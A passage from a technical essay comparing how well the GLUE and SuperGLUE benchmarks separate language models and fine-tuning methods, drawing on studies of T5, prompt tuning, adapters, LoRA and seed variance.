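| MRPC | GLUE | 2.5 | 0.87 | 3 |
| CB | SuperGLUE | 5.3 | 2.90 | 2 |

SuperGLUE has the two best tasks by this measure, but also the worst. ReCoRD combines a wide gap with little noise, which fits its 100,000 training examples and 10,000 test items. CB has so few examples that its noise is more than half the gap. It is also the only task on which the models are out of order, with T5-Large ahead of T5-3B.

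The three SuperGLUE tasks with the least training data, CB, COPA and WSC, account for about 40% of the gap between the two models. They also account for about 86% of the variance between runs summed over the eight tasks. On GLUE, CoLA and RTE account for 63% of the gap. Some of GLUE's other tasks also separate the models well, because large datasets make even a small gap reliable. For example, the gap on QQP is only 1.9 points, but that is 21 standard deviations.

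RTE also shows the noise directly, because both suites use the same RTE data. T5-Small scored 69.9 on it in GLUE and 73.3 in SuperGLUE, and only the fine-tuning runs and the choice of checkpoint differed.

### Evidence from individual test items

Comparing averages shows which tasks separated a particular set of models. Vania and colleagues asked which datasets could separate the strongest models of 2021 from slightly better ones. Their measure, locally estimated headroom, is the slope of an item's curve at the ability of the best model, ALBERT-XXL (a relative of BERT). For each of 29 datasets, they reported the 75th percentile of these slopes, the value that a quarter of the dataset's items exceed.

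Quoref, HellaSwag and MC-TACO, none of which is in GLUE or SuperGLUE, were best at telling models apart. Quoref's questions require working out what pronouns and other expressions in a passage refer to, and MC-TACO's are about time, such as how long an event is likely to last. SNLI, MNLI and CB had the flattest curves. Vania's group considered all three largely saturated, including MNLI from GLUE and CB from SuperGLUE.

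The result for MNLI is compatible with its high ratio in the T5 comparison, because locally estimated headroom measures how useful a single item is, whereas the T5 ratio reflects the whole test set. MNLI has almost 20,000 test items, so it can separate two models even if each item contributes little, unlike a smaller dataset with equally flat curves.

The study can't show which suite is better overall. It left out datasets on which the best model had outscored people by more than three points, which left only MNLI and RTE from GLUE. It also omitted ReCoRD and MultiRC from SuperGLUE.

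Some of its test sets were also tiny. For datasets with private test labels, Vania and colleagues used half of the development set as a test set. This left 139 items for RTE, 52 for WSC, 50 for COPA and only 28 for CB, whose 75th percentile therefore depends on about seven items. Vania's group also refitted the curves without the items that every model got right or every model got wrong. The discrimination estimates for CB, WSC and MC-TACO changed by more than 0.04, compared with a median change of 0.016 across datasets. These results alone would be weak evidence for ranking CB last, but CB also came last in the T5 results.

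SuperGLUE's organisers used the gap between people's and BERT's scores to choose its tasks. Vania and colleagues also compared a similar gap, between people and RoBERTa-large, with locally estimated headroom on the 22 datasets that had a human score. The correlation was only 0.21, so the gap would explain about 4% of the variation in how well datasets separate strong models. With so few datasets, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6, which means the gap may be a moderately good guide or no guide at all.

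The gap between models and people on a dataset is probably only weakly related to how well the dataset separates models. A large gap can come from items that every model fails, and those items don't separate the models. WinoGrande, a set of pronoun problems similar to WSC, was hard for every model in the study. Models can also score close to people on average and still differ from one another on a minority of items. BoolQ had more easy items than any other dataset, and RoBERTa-large was only 3.3 points behind people on it, yet BoolQ separates the T5 models better than any task except ReCoRD.

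BoolQ's 20 most discriminating items all have the answer "no", which is the less common answer, while 19 of its 20 easiest items have the answer "yes". BoolQ may therefore separate models partly by how readily they answer "no".

### How rankings depend on the choice of tasks

If tasks differ this much, the ranking of models should depend on which tasks a suite includes. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested this by ranking 55 models, mostly variations on the same basic design, on every combination of SuperGLUE's eight tasks.

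There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight tasks, and six different models ranked first across these combinations. Dehghani and colleagues found almost 60 different orders of the top three or top five models among the 70 combinations. Six different models also ranked first on the individual tasks.

They also measured how well the ranking on each task matches the ranking on the full suite. They used the Kendall correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.648, so a single task agreed with the full suite on about 82% of pairs. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because each task is part of the full score.

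Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a method may look superior because the benchmark happens to include tasks that suit it. Their results support this for models near the top, but they don't show how much of the disagreement between rankings reflects real differences in the models' strengths. Many of the 55 models were probably about equally good, and noise alone would change their order. Scores on COPA and CB vary by almost three points between runs of the same model, which is enough to change the winner on a small subset of tasks.

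The rankings were also far from random. If the winner of each of the 70 combinations had been chosen at random, about 40 of the 55 models would have come first at least once, or somewhat fewer because the combinations overlap. Only six did. In a closer comparison of a few architectures, three never reached the top five in any of the combinations that the paper lists. Dehghani's group accepts that suites can filter out architectures that do poorly on most tasks. The order of the best models is therefore the part of the ranking most sensitive to the choice of tasks.

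They did not repeat the analysis on GLUE, so it is unclear whether SuperGLUE's rankings are more or less stable than GLUE's. SuperGLUE's tasks are more varied, which should make its rankings depend more on the choice.

### How rankings depend on the averaging method

The ranking can change with how the scores are combined, even when the tasks stay the same. A plain average gives the most influence to the tasks on which scores vary most. In the T5 comparison, COPA accounts for almost a quarter of the gap on SuperGLUE, although it is one of the noisiest tasks.

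One alternative is to treat each task as a voter that ranks the systems. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) applied several voting rules to 30 entries on the GLUE leaderboard and 22 on SuperGLUE's. The plurality rule counts how many tasks a system wins. The Borda rule gives a system points for its place in each task's ranking. The Copeland rule compares systems in pairs, and the system that does better on more tasks wins the pair.

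On GLUE, every rule chose the same winner as the plain average. On SuperGLUE, the plurality, Copeland and Dowdall rules chose a different winner from the average. The Dowdall rule gives one point for first place, half a point for second, a third of a point for third and so on. Some rules moved the human baseline up by as many as 13 places on GLUE, because people are the best on several tasks but far behind on others, such as QQP.

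The correlations that Rofin and colleagues report between complete rankings are harder to accept. They give a Kendall correlation of 0.41 between the plain average and the Borda rule on GLUE, but they also report that the two methods agree on which systems are in the top three, the top seven, the bottom seven and the bottom five. Both results can be true only if the methods disagree about the order of nearly every pair of systems within those groups, which is very unlikely for two such similar methods.

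Voting also has drawbacks. Because it uses only the order of the scores, a lead of 0.1 points on a task counts as much as a lead of 10, and a tiny lead is often noise. Rules based only on wins or on the worst defeat also leave many ties. The plurality rule left 25 of the 30 GLUE systems and 17 of the 22 SuperGLUE systems tied with another. The Borda rule left almost no ties, but adding a system to the leaderboard sometimes changed the order of two systems already on it, which can't happen with an average.

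Another option is to combine the same task scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. This penalises a system for doing badly on any one task. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) reports that this moves humans from third place to first on SuperGLUE, with 88.7 to 87.6 for Microsoft's DeBERTa. On the official average, DeBERTa leads humans by 90.3 to 89.8.

However, people lead the new ranking because it covers ten tasks instead of eight, not because it uses a geometric mean. The two added tasks are SuperGLUE's unscored diagnostic sets: the entailment items inherited from GLUE, and a test of gender bias called Winogender. People do much better than DeBERTa on both. On the eight official tasks, DeBERTa still leads by geometric mean, 89.9 to 89.1. On all ten, people lead even by the plain average, 89.4 to 88.3.

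## How far apart fine-tuning methods score on each suite

Researchers compare fine-tuning methods by starting from the same pretrained model and changing only how they train it on the tasks. SuperGLUE is much better than GLUE at separating methods that freeze most of the model from methods that train all of it, but it has no clear advantage when every method trains the whole model.

### Training the whole model or only a small part

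He, Zheng and colleagues (2022) make the most direct comparison in *HyperPrompt*. They trained one copy of T5-Large on all the tasks in a suite together. The baseline is this training alone, and two other methods also add a small number of parameters for each task. HyperFormer++ adds adapters, and HyperPrompt adds trainable vectors to the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. In both methods, a hypernetwork (a small network that outputs another network's weights) generates the additions, so the model can share what it learns across tasks.

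He and colleagues tested these two methods both with the whole model in training and with T5 frozen.

| Method | What it trains | GLUE | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain multi-task training | Everything | 88.3 | 85.9 |
| HyperFormer++ | Everything | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| HyperPrompt | Everything | 89.4 | 87.0 |
| HyperFormer++ | Added parameters only | 87.3 | 80.5 |
| HyperPrompt | Added parameters only | 87.5 | 81.5 |

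With T5 frozen, HyperFormer++ scores 1.5 points lower on GLUE and 5.9 points lower on SuperGLUE. HyperPrompt scores 1.9 and 5.5 points lower. An earlier study found that adapters could compete with full fine-tuning, but it tested them only on GLUE and with smaller versions of T5. Only the GLUE scores here support that conclusion.

Noise does not explain the larger gaps on SuperGLUE. For methods that train all the weights, the typical standard deviation over three runs was 0.28 points on GLUE and 0.37 on SuperGLUE. Freezing the pretrained weights lowers HyperFormer++'s score by 5 standard deviations on GLUE and 16 on SuperGLUE, and HyperPrompt's by 7 and 15. Measured this way, the gaps are between two and three times as large on SuperGLUE as on GLUE, compared with 1.3 times for the five sizes of T5. He et al. give no standard deviations for the frozen versions, which may be noisier.

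The next table shows how many points each method loses on each task when T5 is frozen. For tasks with two metrics, it uses their average.

| Task | Suite | Training examples | HyperFormer++ | HyperPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | SuperGLUE | 400 | 10.0 | 15.5 |
| WSC | SuperGLUE | 554 | 8.6 | 9.8 |
| CoLA | GLUE | 8,551 | 4.4 | 7.1 |
| RTE | SuperGLUE | 2,490 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| WiC | SuperGLUE | 5,428 | 6.7 | 3.1 |
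| CB | SuperGLUE | 250 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
| MultiRC | SuperGLUE | 5,100 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ | SuperGLUE | 9,427 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| RTE | GLUE | 2,490 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| QQP | GLUE | 363,846 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| ReCoRD | SuperGLUE | 100,730 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| MNLI | GLUE | 392,702 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| MRPC | GLUE | 3,668 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| QNLI | GLUE | 104,743 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | GLUE | 67,349 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| STS-B | GLUE | 5,749 | 0.5 | −0.6 |

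COPA, WSC and CB, the three noisiest SuperGLUE tasks, account for half of HyperFormer++'s loss on the suite and almost two-thirds of HyperPrompt's. Even without these tasks, both methods lose more on SuperGLUE than on GLUE. On the other five tasks, HyperFormer++ loses an average of 4.6 points, about three times its loss on GLUE, and HyperPrompt loses an average of 3.1 points, about one and a half times its loss on GLUE.

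### Methods that all train the whole model

Among the three methods that train the whole model, the highest and lowest scores differ by 1.1 points on both suites. He et al. compared seven methods in all, including versions of adapters and prompt tuning that also train the rest of the model, on two sizes of T5.

| Model | Suite | Lowest | Highest | Spread | Standard deviation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
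| T5-Base | GLUE | 84.8 | 86.8 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 4.0 |
| T5-Base | SuperGLUE | 77.2 | 78.9 | 1.7 | 0.44 | 3.9 |
| T5-Large | GLUE | 88.3 | 89.4 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 3.9 |
| T5-Large | SuperGLUE | 85.6 | 87.0 | 1.4 | 0.37 | 3.7 |

Both suites detect differences among the seven methods, but SuperGLUE is no better at it than GLUE. On each suite, the variance between the methods' averages is five to seven times what seed noise alone would produce, and a ratio of about 2.8 would be significant at the 5% level.

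The SuperGLUE scores may be so close partly because He's group chose where to put the added parameters separately for each suite. T5 has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the answer. On T5-Base, moving HyperFormer++'s adapters between the encoder, the decoder and both changed its GLUE score by at most 0.8 points, but its SuperGLUE score by up to 3.8. The group then put adapters in both halves for GLUE and only in the decoder for SuperGLUE. With adapters in both halves, HyperFormer++ would have scored 74.8 on SuperGLUE, 2.4 points below plain training instead of 1.0 above it. The group suspects that new parameters in the encoder need a different learning rate, so this gap may be due more to a poorly chosen learning rate than to the method itself.

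GLUE can also be the better suite for comparing training methods. In the original T5 experiments, training one model on all tasks at once, instead of fine-tuning it separately on each, lowered the GLUE score by 1.9 points and the SuperGLUE score by 4.1. These drops are similar relative to the variation across ten repeated baseline runs, at 8 and 10 standard deviations. But when the experiments compared ten ways of mixing the tasks during training, scores ranged over 5.8 points on GLUE and 6.6 on SuperGLUE, which is 25 standard deviations on GLUE and only 16 on SuperGLUE.

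### A wide spread from one failing method

Shi and Lipani (2023), in *DEPT*, list scores on both suites for many more parameter-efficient methods. Their own method, decomposed prompt tuning (DePT), shortens the usual prompt of 100 trainable vectors and uses the saved parameters for a low-rank update, similar to LoRA's, to the vectors that represent the input words. All the methods below adapt T5-Base to one task at a time. AdapterDrop uses adapters but omits them from the lower layers.

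| Method | Parameters trained | GLUE | SuperGLUE (five tasks) | Origin of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 220 million | 84.9 | 73.9 | Earlier paper |
| Adapters | 1.9 million | 84.5 | 75.7 | Earlier paper |
| AdapterDrop | 1.1 million | 84.4 | 75.3 | Earlier paper |
| BitFit | 280,000 | 83.3 | 72.5 | Earlier paper |
| LoRA | 3.8 million | 85.3 | 76.5 | Unclear |
| Prompt tuning | 76,800 | 84.8 | 60.0 | New runs |
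| DePT | 76,800 | 85.9 | 76.5 | New runs |

Only the last two rows are clearly Shi and Lipani's own results. They credit the LoRA scores to an earlier paper but also describe training LoRA themselves. Some differences between rows may therefore come from how different teams trained their models.

The methods' scores span 2.6 points on GLUE and 16.5 on SuperGLUE, but the SuperGLUE spread falls to 4.0 points without prompt tuning. Prompt tuning is 0.1 points behind full fine-tuning on GLUE and 13.9 behind on SuperGLUE, where it barely learned some of the tasks. It scored 50.8 on WiC, where guessing gives 50, and 63.7 on BoolQ, where always answering "yes" gives about 62.

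The SuperGLUE average leaves out COPA, RTE (which counts towards GLUE) and ReCoRD, the task that best separated the T5 models. Several test sets are half of the original development set, as in the study by Vania and colleagues, so WSC has only 52 items and CB has 28. These small test sets give one method's five-task average a standard error of about 2 points, compared with roughly 0.7 for GLUE. Apart from prompt tuning's failure, GLUE may therefore separate these methods better.

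LoRA's 2.6-point lead over full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE comes entirely from two small tasks, CB and WSC. LoRA got two more answers right on CB and four more on WSC, which together add 3 points to its average. Full fine-tuning was slightly ahead on average across the other three tasks. DePT has the same scores as LoRA on CB and WSC, and its average on the other three is also slightly below full fine-tuning's.

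Even those WSC answers may not reflect any skill. Adapters, AdapterDrop, LoRA and DePT all scored exactly 67.3 on WSC, or 35 out of 52. Another prompt-based method in the paper, MPT, scored 67.3 whether it had 4, 16 or 32 training examples. Most likely, all these models gave the same answer to every item.

### The same frozen model with different starting prompts

*SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) compares methods without using copied scores and gives the standard deviation of every result. The method it introduces adds a stage to prompt tuning, in which researchers first train a prompt on one or more source tasks, then use it as the starting point for the target task. The model stays frozen throughout.

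Vu and colleagues tried 14 choices of source tasks with T5-Base, including MNLI alone, translation, summarisation, and all of GLUE. Average scores ranged from 80.3 to 82.8 on GLUE and from 64.0 to 73.2 on SuperGLUE. SuperGLUE's spread is 3.7 times as wide, but its noise is also about twice as large. Measured in standard deviations, the spread is 11 on GLUE and 18 on SuperGLUE, which is 1.7 times as wide. The GLUE tasks were the best source on both suites, and a collection of common-sense tasks was the worst.

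Ordinary prompt tuning scored 81.2 on GLUE and 66.6 on SuperGLUE in this study. The SuperGLUE score was not as low as in Shi and Lipani's table. The two studies froze different versions of T5. Shi and Lipani used the original, whose pretraining included labelled examples from both suites. Vu and colleagues used a later version that was pretrained only on unlabelled text, then trained further to continue ordinary text. The labelled examples may have helped prompt tuning come so close to full fine-tuning on GLUE in Shi and Lipani's study.

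### Why the gaps are wider on SuperGLUE

#### Less training data

A method that trains few parameters relies heavily on what the frozen model can already do. A large training set can partly make up for what the model can't do, but most SuperGLUE tasks don't have one. Freezing T5 lowered the score least on ReCoRD, the only SuperGLUE task with a large training set.

Shi and Lipani provide a more direct test by repeating part of their comparison on both suites with very few training examples. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among three methods: prompt tuning, MPT and DePT.

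| Training examples per task | GLUE | GLUE spread | SuperGLUE (five tasks) | SuperGLUE spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.7 to 67.3 | 12.6 | 57.7 to 65.1 | 7.4 |
| 16 | 56.7 to 71.9 | 15.2 | 55.8 to 64.7 | 8.9 |
| 32 | 55.1 to 73.4 | 18.3 | 61.7 to 67.1 | 5.4 |
| Full training set | 84.8 to 85.9 | 1.1 | 60.0 to 76.5 | 16.5 |

When both suites have equally little training data, the fine-tuning methods' scores are more spread out on GLUE than on SuperGLUE. This suggests that GLUE's large training sets do more than its easy questions to keep the methods' scores close together. With few training examples, SuperGLUE's spread is narrow partly because scores on its two-choice tasks are close to what guessing would produce.

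The comparison is not quite fair to prompt tuning, because it started from scratch, while DePT's runs with few examples started from a prompt trained on another task. The possible source tasks included GLUE's MNLI, QQP and SST-2. Even without those three tasks, DePT scored almost 15 points higher than prompt tuning on GLUE with 32 examples.

SPoT's results also suggest that the amount of training data matters. Starting from a prompt trained on the GLUE tasks raised the average by 1.6 points on GLUE and 6.6 on SuperGLUE. In a separate experiment, starting from a prompt trained only on MNLI raised COPA from 56.7 to 69.3. Training on a large task can therefore partly make up for a lack of data on a small one.

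Data can't be the whole explanation. MRPC and STS-B also have small training sets, yet freezing T5-Large made almost no difference to them.

#### Longer inputs

The average training input has 286 tokens (words or parts of words) in MultiRC, 211 in ReCoRD and 108 in BoolQ. The longest average in GLUE is 54, in RTE. There is only weak evidence that training a small number of parameters works worse on long passages, though it seems plausible. In He's comparison, freezing the model lowered scores most on COPA, whose items are three short sentences, and relatively little on ReCoRD. Prompt tuning also failed on WiC, whose inputs average only 18 tokens.

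#### What the frozen model can already do

Prompt tuning only adds vectors to the input, so the frozen model must already have most of the skills a task needs, including the ability to answer in the right form.

Lester and colleagues found that frozen models sometimes can't produce a valid label. T5 was originally pretrained to fill gaps in a text, starting every answer with a special marker. When they froze models trained only this way, the three middle sizes never learned to write a valid label on many SuperGLUE tasks and scored zero. These models often copied part of the input or wrote nothing. The smallest model did better than these three, and the results hardly changed between runs, so neither model size nor random seed explains the failures. Training the models further to continue ordinary text fixed the problem.

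Failures of this kind can greatly widen a suite's spread. *Residual Prompt Tuning* (Razdaibiedina, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared four versions of prompt tuning on SuperGLUE, three of which pass the prompt through a small network during training. Their averages ranged from 43.2 to 71.4 with T5-Large, but only from 57.7 to 61.2 with the smaller BERT.

The weakest version on T5-Large scored 0.0 on COPA and 15.2 on WiC. Guessing would give about 50 on either task. Most likely, T5 was not writing valid answers. BERT can't fail this way because its output layer chooses from a fixed list of labels. Much of the 28-point spread on T5-Large may therefore come from whether the model wrote valid answers rather than from how well each method taught the task.

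### Prompt tuning at different model sizes

If frozen models lack the necessary skills, prompt tuning should improve as models grow. The SuperGLUE scores from Vu and colleagues support this. The "GLUE first" column shows scores for models fully fine-tuned on the GLUE tasks and then on each SuperGLUE task. This is a fairer comparison for SPoT, whose prompt is also trained on GLUE first.

| Model | Full fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning, GLUE first | Prompt tuning | SPoT | Full fine-tuning's lead over prompt tuning |
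|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (60 million) | 62.8 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 64.5 | 3.0 |
| Base (220 million) | 73.7 | 79.2 | 63.1 | 73.2 | 10.6 |
| Large (770 million) | 81.3 | 84.5 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 6.8 |
| XL (3 billion) | 83.1 | 88.0 | 79.2 | 88.7 | 3.9 |
| XXL (11 billion) | 89.9 | 90.1 | 88.8 | 91.2 | 1.1 |

From Base upwards, the gap between full fine-tuning and prompt tuning shrinks with each increase in model size. The gap is also small for the smallest model, but only because full fine-tuning does badly there too. Part of the 10.6-point gap at Base comes from short training. With almost nine times as many training steps, prompt tuning reached 66.6, reducing the gap to 7.1 points.

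Lester and colleagues conclude that prompt tuning matches full fine-tuning at 11 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained five prompts for each task, and the average score was 90.5, slightly above both full fine-tuning scores in the table. The table's score for prompt tuning is 88.8, slightly below both. These two prompt tuning scores differ by 1.7 points, more than either differs from the full fine-tuning scores, so the evidence shows only that the two methods perform about equally well.

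Prompt length and starting values also mattered less for the largest model. Smaller models usually needed prompts of many vectors and did much better when these started from the vectors of real words. The 11-billion-parameter model did well with a single vector, and the starting value made no visible difference. This fits the idea that a large model already has the skills and the prompt only has to indicate which to use.

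How prompt tuning compares with full fine-tuning therefore depends on both the suite and the model. In Shi and Lipani's comparison on T5-Base, prompt tuning scores about as well as full fine-tuning on GLUE but far worse on SuperGLUE. On the largest T5, the two methods differ little even on SuperGLUE.

SPoT's margin depends just as much on which kind of full fine-tuning it is compared with. On the XL model, it beats ordinary full fine-tuning by 5.6 points, but beats full fine-tuning that also starts with GLUE by only 0.7. On the Base model, it trails that stronger baseline by 6 points.

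Vu's group also submitted SPoT's predictions to the SuperGLUE leaderboard. SPoT scored 89.2 with the 11-billion-parameter model, while the fully fine-tuned T5 of the same size had scored 89.3. SPoT trained about 410,000 parameters per task, some 27,000 times fewer than full fine-tuning. It scored higher than the fine-tuned T5 on CB, COPA and RTE, the same on WSC, and lower on the other four tasks.

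The T5 and SPoT leaderboard entries differ in the pretrained model as well as the fine-tuning method. The T5 entry used the original model, whose pretraining included labelled tasks, while SPoT used the later one. The difference between two such scores also has a standard error of roughly 0.6 points from the choice of test items, if the errors are independent. The 0.1-point gap is therefore compatible with a true difference of about a point in either direction.

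## Why a fair comparison of fine-tuning methods needs more than hard tasks

Harder tasks widen the gaps between fine-tuning methods, but the way researchers run the comparison can widen them too. *Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with adapters, prefix tuning, LoRA and BitFit under stricter rules than many earlier papers followed. Every method started from RoBERTa-base, the smaller version of RoBERTa. Chen's group used twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, training each method with 20 seeds on the eight smaller tasks and 10 seeds on the four largest.

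### Choosing a checkpoint on the data used for the final score

Researchers usually test a model on held-out examples after every epoch (one pass through the training data) and keep the best checkpoint. Many papers then report that checkpoint's score on the same examples. According to Chen and colleagues, these include the prompt-tuning papers by Lester's and Vu's groups. The original LoRA and BitFit papers used separate examples for choosing the checkpoint and reporting its score.

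To measure the effect, they split RTE's development set in half. They scored every model on the second half, but chose the checkpoint on either the first half or the second. The table gives mean accuracy over 20 runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Method | Checkpoint chosen on the other half | Checkpoint chosen on the scored half | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 79.28 (1.9) | 79.62 (2.2) | 0.34 |
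| Adapters | 76.55 (3.6) | 78.42 (3.7) | 1.87 |
| LoRA | 75.11 (3.3) | 77.70 (4.6) | 2.59 |
| BitFit | 66.76 (13.0) | 68.20 (13.7) | 1.44 |
| Prefix tuning | 57.84 (4.9) | 67.19 (11.4) | 9.35 |

Reusing the data hardly helped full fine-tuning but raised prefix tuning's score by more than nine points. It also cut full fine-tuning's lead over adapters from 2.7 points to 1.2, and its lead over LoRA from 4.2 to 1.9. A researcher who saw only the inflated scores could easily conclude that these methods match full fine-tuning.

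Half of the development set has only about 139 items, so a score near 75% has a standard error of almost 4 points. Training lasted up to 50 epochs, and the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A method whose score swings widely from one epoch to the next benefits more from this luck than one whose score soon settles.

Luck may not explain all of prefix tuning's gain. The standard deviation of its scores more than doubled, which suggests that some runs learned the task while others stayed near 53%, the score for always giving the more common answer. Training stopped after ten epochs without improvement, so how long each run lasted depended on which half of the data was used to check for improvement. Chen's group did not swap the two halves, so part of the nine-point gain may be specific to this split.

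### Wide gaps and clear gaps

For the main comparison, Chen and colleagues set aside 10% of each training set for choosing checkpoints and used the original development set only for the final score. This removes the leak, but it leaves only 25 examples for choosing a checkpoint on CB and 40 on COPA.

Two of their results show why a wide gap can be weak evidence. One measure of how clear a gap is, the effect size, divides the difference between two means by the typical standard deviation of a single run:

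d = (mean of A − mean of B) / s, where s = √((s_A² + s_B²) / 2)

| | CB (F1) | MNLI (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 70.00 | 87.42 |
| Adapters | 77.49 | 86.88 |
| Gap | 7.49 for adapters | 0.54 for full fine-tuning |
| Standard deviation of one run | 13.26 | 0.19 |
| Effect size | 0.6 | 2.9 |

The gap between the methods is 14 times as wide on CB as on MNLI, but it is about five times as large on MNLI relative to the variation between training runs. If scores follow a normal distribution, a researcher who trains each method once will rank the methods in the wrong order about a third of the time on CB and 2% of the time on MNLI.

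Chen's group ran each method 20 times on CB, which reduces the standard error of the difference to 4.2 points. The gap is then 1.8 standard errors, just below the usual threshold of 1.96 but above the threshold of about 1.7 for the one-sided test they used. They applied that test in both directions to 48 comparisons (four methods on twelve tasks), so about five would appear significant even if all the methods were equally good.

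The choice of questions adds noise that more seeds would not remove. For models tested on the same questions, this noise produces an error of roughly 5 points on CB, which has 56 development questions, and 0.34 points on MNLI, which has 9,815. With seed noise included, the gap is about 1.1 standard errors on CB and 1.5 on MNLI. These figures are conservative because averaging over seeds also removes some of the question noise. MNLI gives the clearer result, but neither gap is certain to reappear on new questions.

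The same calculation works for groups of tasks. The next table covers every method except prefix tuning, which scored far below the others on SuperGLUE.

| Tasks | Spread of the four methods | Standard deviation of one run's average | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six from GLUE | 0.75 | 0.18 | 4.1 |
| Five from SuperGLUE | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| The six from GLUE, plus RTE | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| The five from SuperGLUE, plus RTE | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.1 |

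Without RTE, which belongs to both suites, the four methods' scores are spread almost five times as widely on the SuperGLUE tasks as on the GLUE tasks, but the noise is about 15 times as large. GLUE therefore separates these methods better. Adding RTE removes that advantage, because LoRA's and BitFit's scores on RTE varied by 8 and 11 points between runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuperGLUE because Chen's group left out ReCoRD, the task that best separated the sizes of T5.

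### How small tasks can decide an average

On WSC, full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and BitFit all scored 63.46%, with a standard deviation of zero over 20 runs. Always giving the more common answer produces the same score, 66 out of 104 items. These models had almost certainly learned nothing about pronouns, and their scores don't distinguish the four methods. Prefix tuning averaged 58.7%, probably because some of its runs also gave the less common answer, often wrongly.

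The identical scores on SST-2 are harder to explain. Full fine-tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA all scored 94.15, again with a standard deviation of zero. Always giving the same answer would score only about 51, so that can't be the explanation. Ten runs with different seeds would almost never agree exactly, let alone for three methods, so these figures may contain an error. Leaving out SST-2 barely changes the comparison between the suites.

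The small tasks have a large effect on the overall ranking, because CB, COPA and WSC make up a quarter of the average.

| Method | All twelve tasks | Without CB, COPA and WSC |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | 80.6 | 84.4 |
| LoRA | 80.3 | 83.6 |
| BitFit | 79.7 | 83.9 |
| Full fine-tuning | 79.4 | 84.9 |
| Prefix tuning | 74.7 | 81.7 |

Full fine-tuning moves from fourth place to first when the three smallest tasks are left out. It trails adapters by 1.2 points across all twelve tasks because of CB and COPA, which together put it 1.6 points behind. It does better on the other ten tasks, which narrows the gap by 0.4 points.

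Which average is more useful depends on the purpose. Full fine-tuning scored only 54.7 on COPA under these rules, where guessing gives 50, and someone with only a few hundred examples would want to know that. But the result does not carry over to other ways of training. In the HyperPrompt experiments, freezing T5 lowered COPA scores by at least 10 points, while in Chen's results adapters on a frozen model beat full fine-tuning by 11. HyperPrompt used a different model and trained it on all the tasks in a suite together, so the fully trained model could apply what it learned from larger tasks. Chen's models learned COPA from 360 examples alone.

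In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the amount of training data but kept the task, MNLI, the same. With 500 examples, LoRA beat full fine-tuning 63.1 to 58.6. It trailed by half a point with 5,000 examples and by 1.5 points with 50,000. Because the task didn't change, its difficulty cannot explain why full fine-tuning overtook LoRA.

A few answers can also decide a much closer comparison. *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Makes a Good Classification Head* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports development-set averages over nine tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, using RoBERTa-large and four seeds. LoRA averages 87.49 and full fine-tuning 86.96. On CB, LoRA scores 100 and full fine-tuning 94.64, a difference of three answers out of 56. Full fine-tuning averages 0.08 points higher on the other eight tasks, so LoRA's entire lead comes from those three answers.

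### How much the random seed can change

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the larger BERT 2,100 times across four GLUE tasks, changing only two random seeds between runs on the same task. One seed set the starting values of the output layer, and the other set the order of the training examples. They tried every combination of 25 values for each seed on CoLA, MRPC and RTE, and every combination of 15 on SST-2.

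The standard deviation was 6.9 points on RTE and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.28 on SST-2, which has far more training data. The two seeds mattered about equally. The best RTE run scored 77.3, compared with about 70 for the same model in two earlier papers. On MRPC, the best BERT run scored 91.4, higher than the published scores of the newer models XLNet, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

These best scores exaggerate the benefit of a lucky seed. Dodge and colleagues tested each run about 30 times during training and had no separate test set, so the best RTE score could be the highest of more than 18,000 scores on the same 277 items. Some of the improvement would probably disappear on new items. The experiment is better evidence that reporting affects comparisons. If one team publishes its best run out of hundreds and another publishes its only run, readers can learn little about the methods from the difference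 in scores.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced much of this variation to the usual training recipe, which lasts three epochs. It uses Adam, a standard method for updating parameters, but omits a correction that makes the first steps smaller. With the usual settings, the correction cuts the first step to about a third of its size:

√(1 − 0.999) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.32

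In the failed run that Mosbach and colleagues examined, the training signal almost vanished in the lower layers, so most of the model stopped learning. They restored the correction and trained for 20 epochs. The table compares the two recipes over 25 seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Task | Mean, usual recipe | Mean, new recipe | Best run, usual recipe | Best run, new recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
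| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) | 67.5 | 71.1 |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) | 91.2 | 91.7 |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) | 64.6 | 65.3 |

The new recipe raised the RTE mean by 16.4 points, as much as the gap between full fine-tuning and prefix tuning on that task in Chen's main comparison. A researcher who looked only at the best runs would have seen a gain of 3.6 points on RTE and less than a point on the other two tasks.

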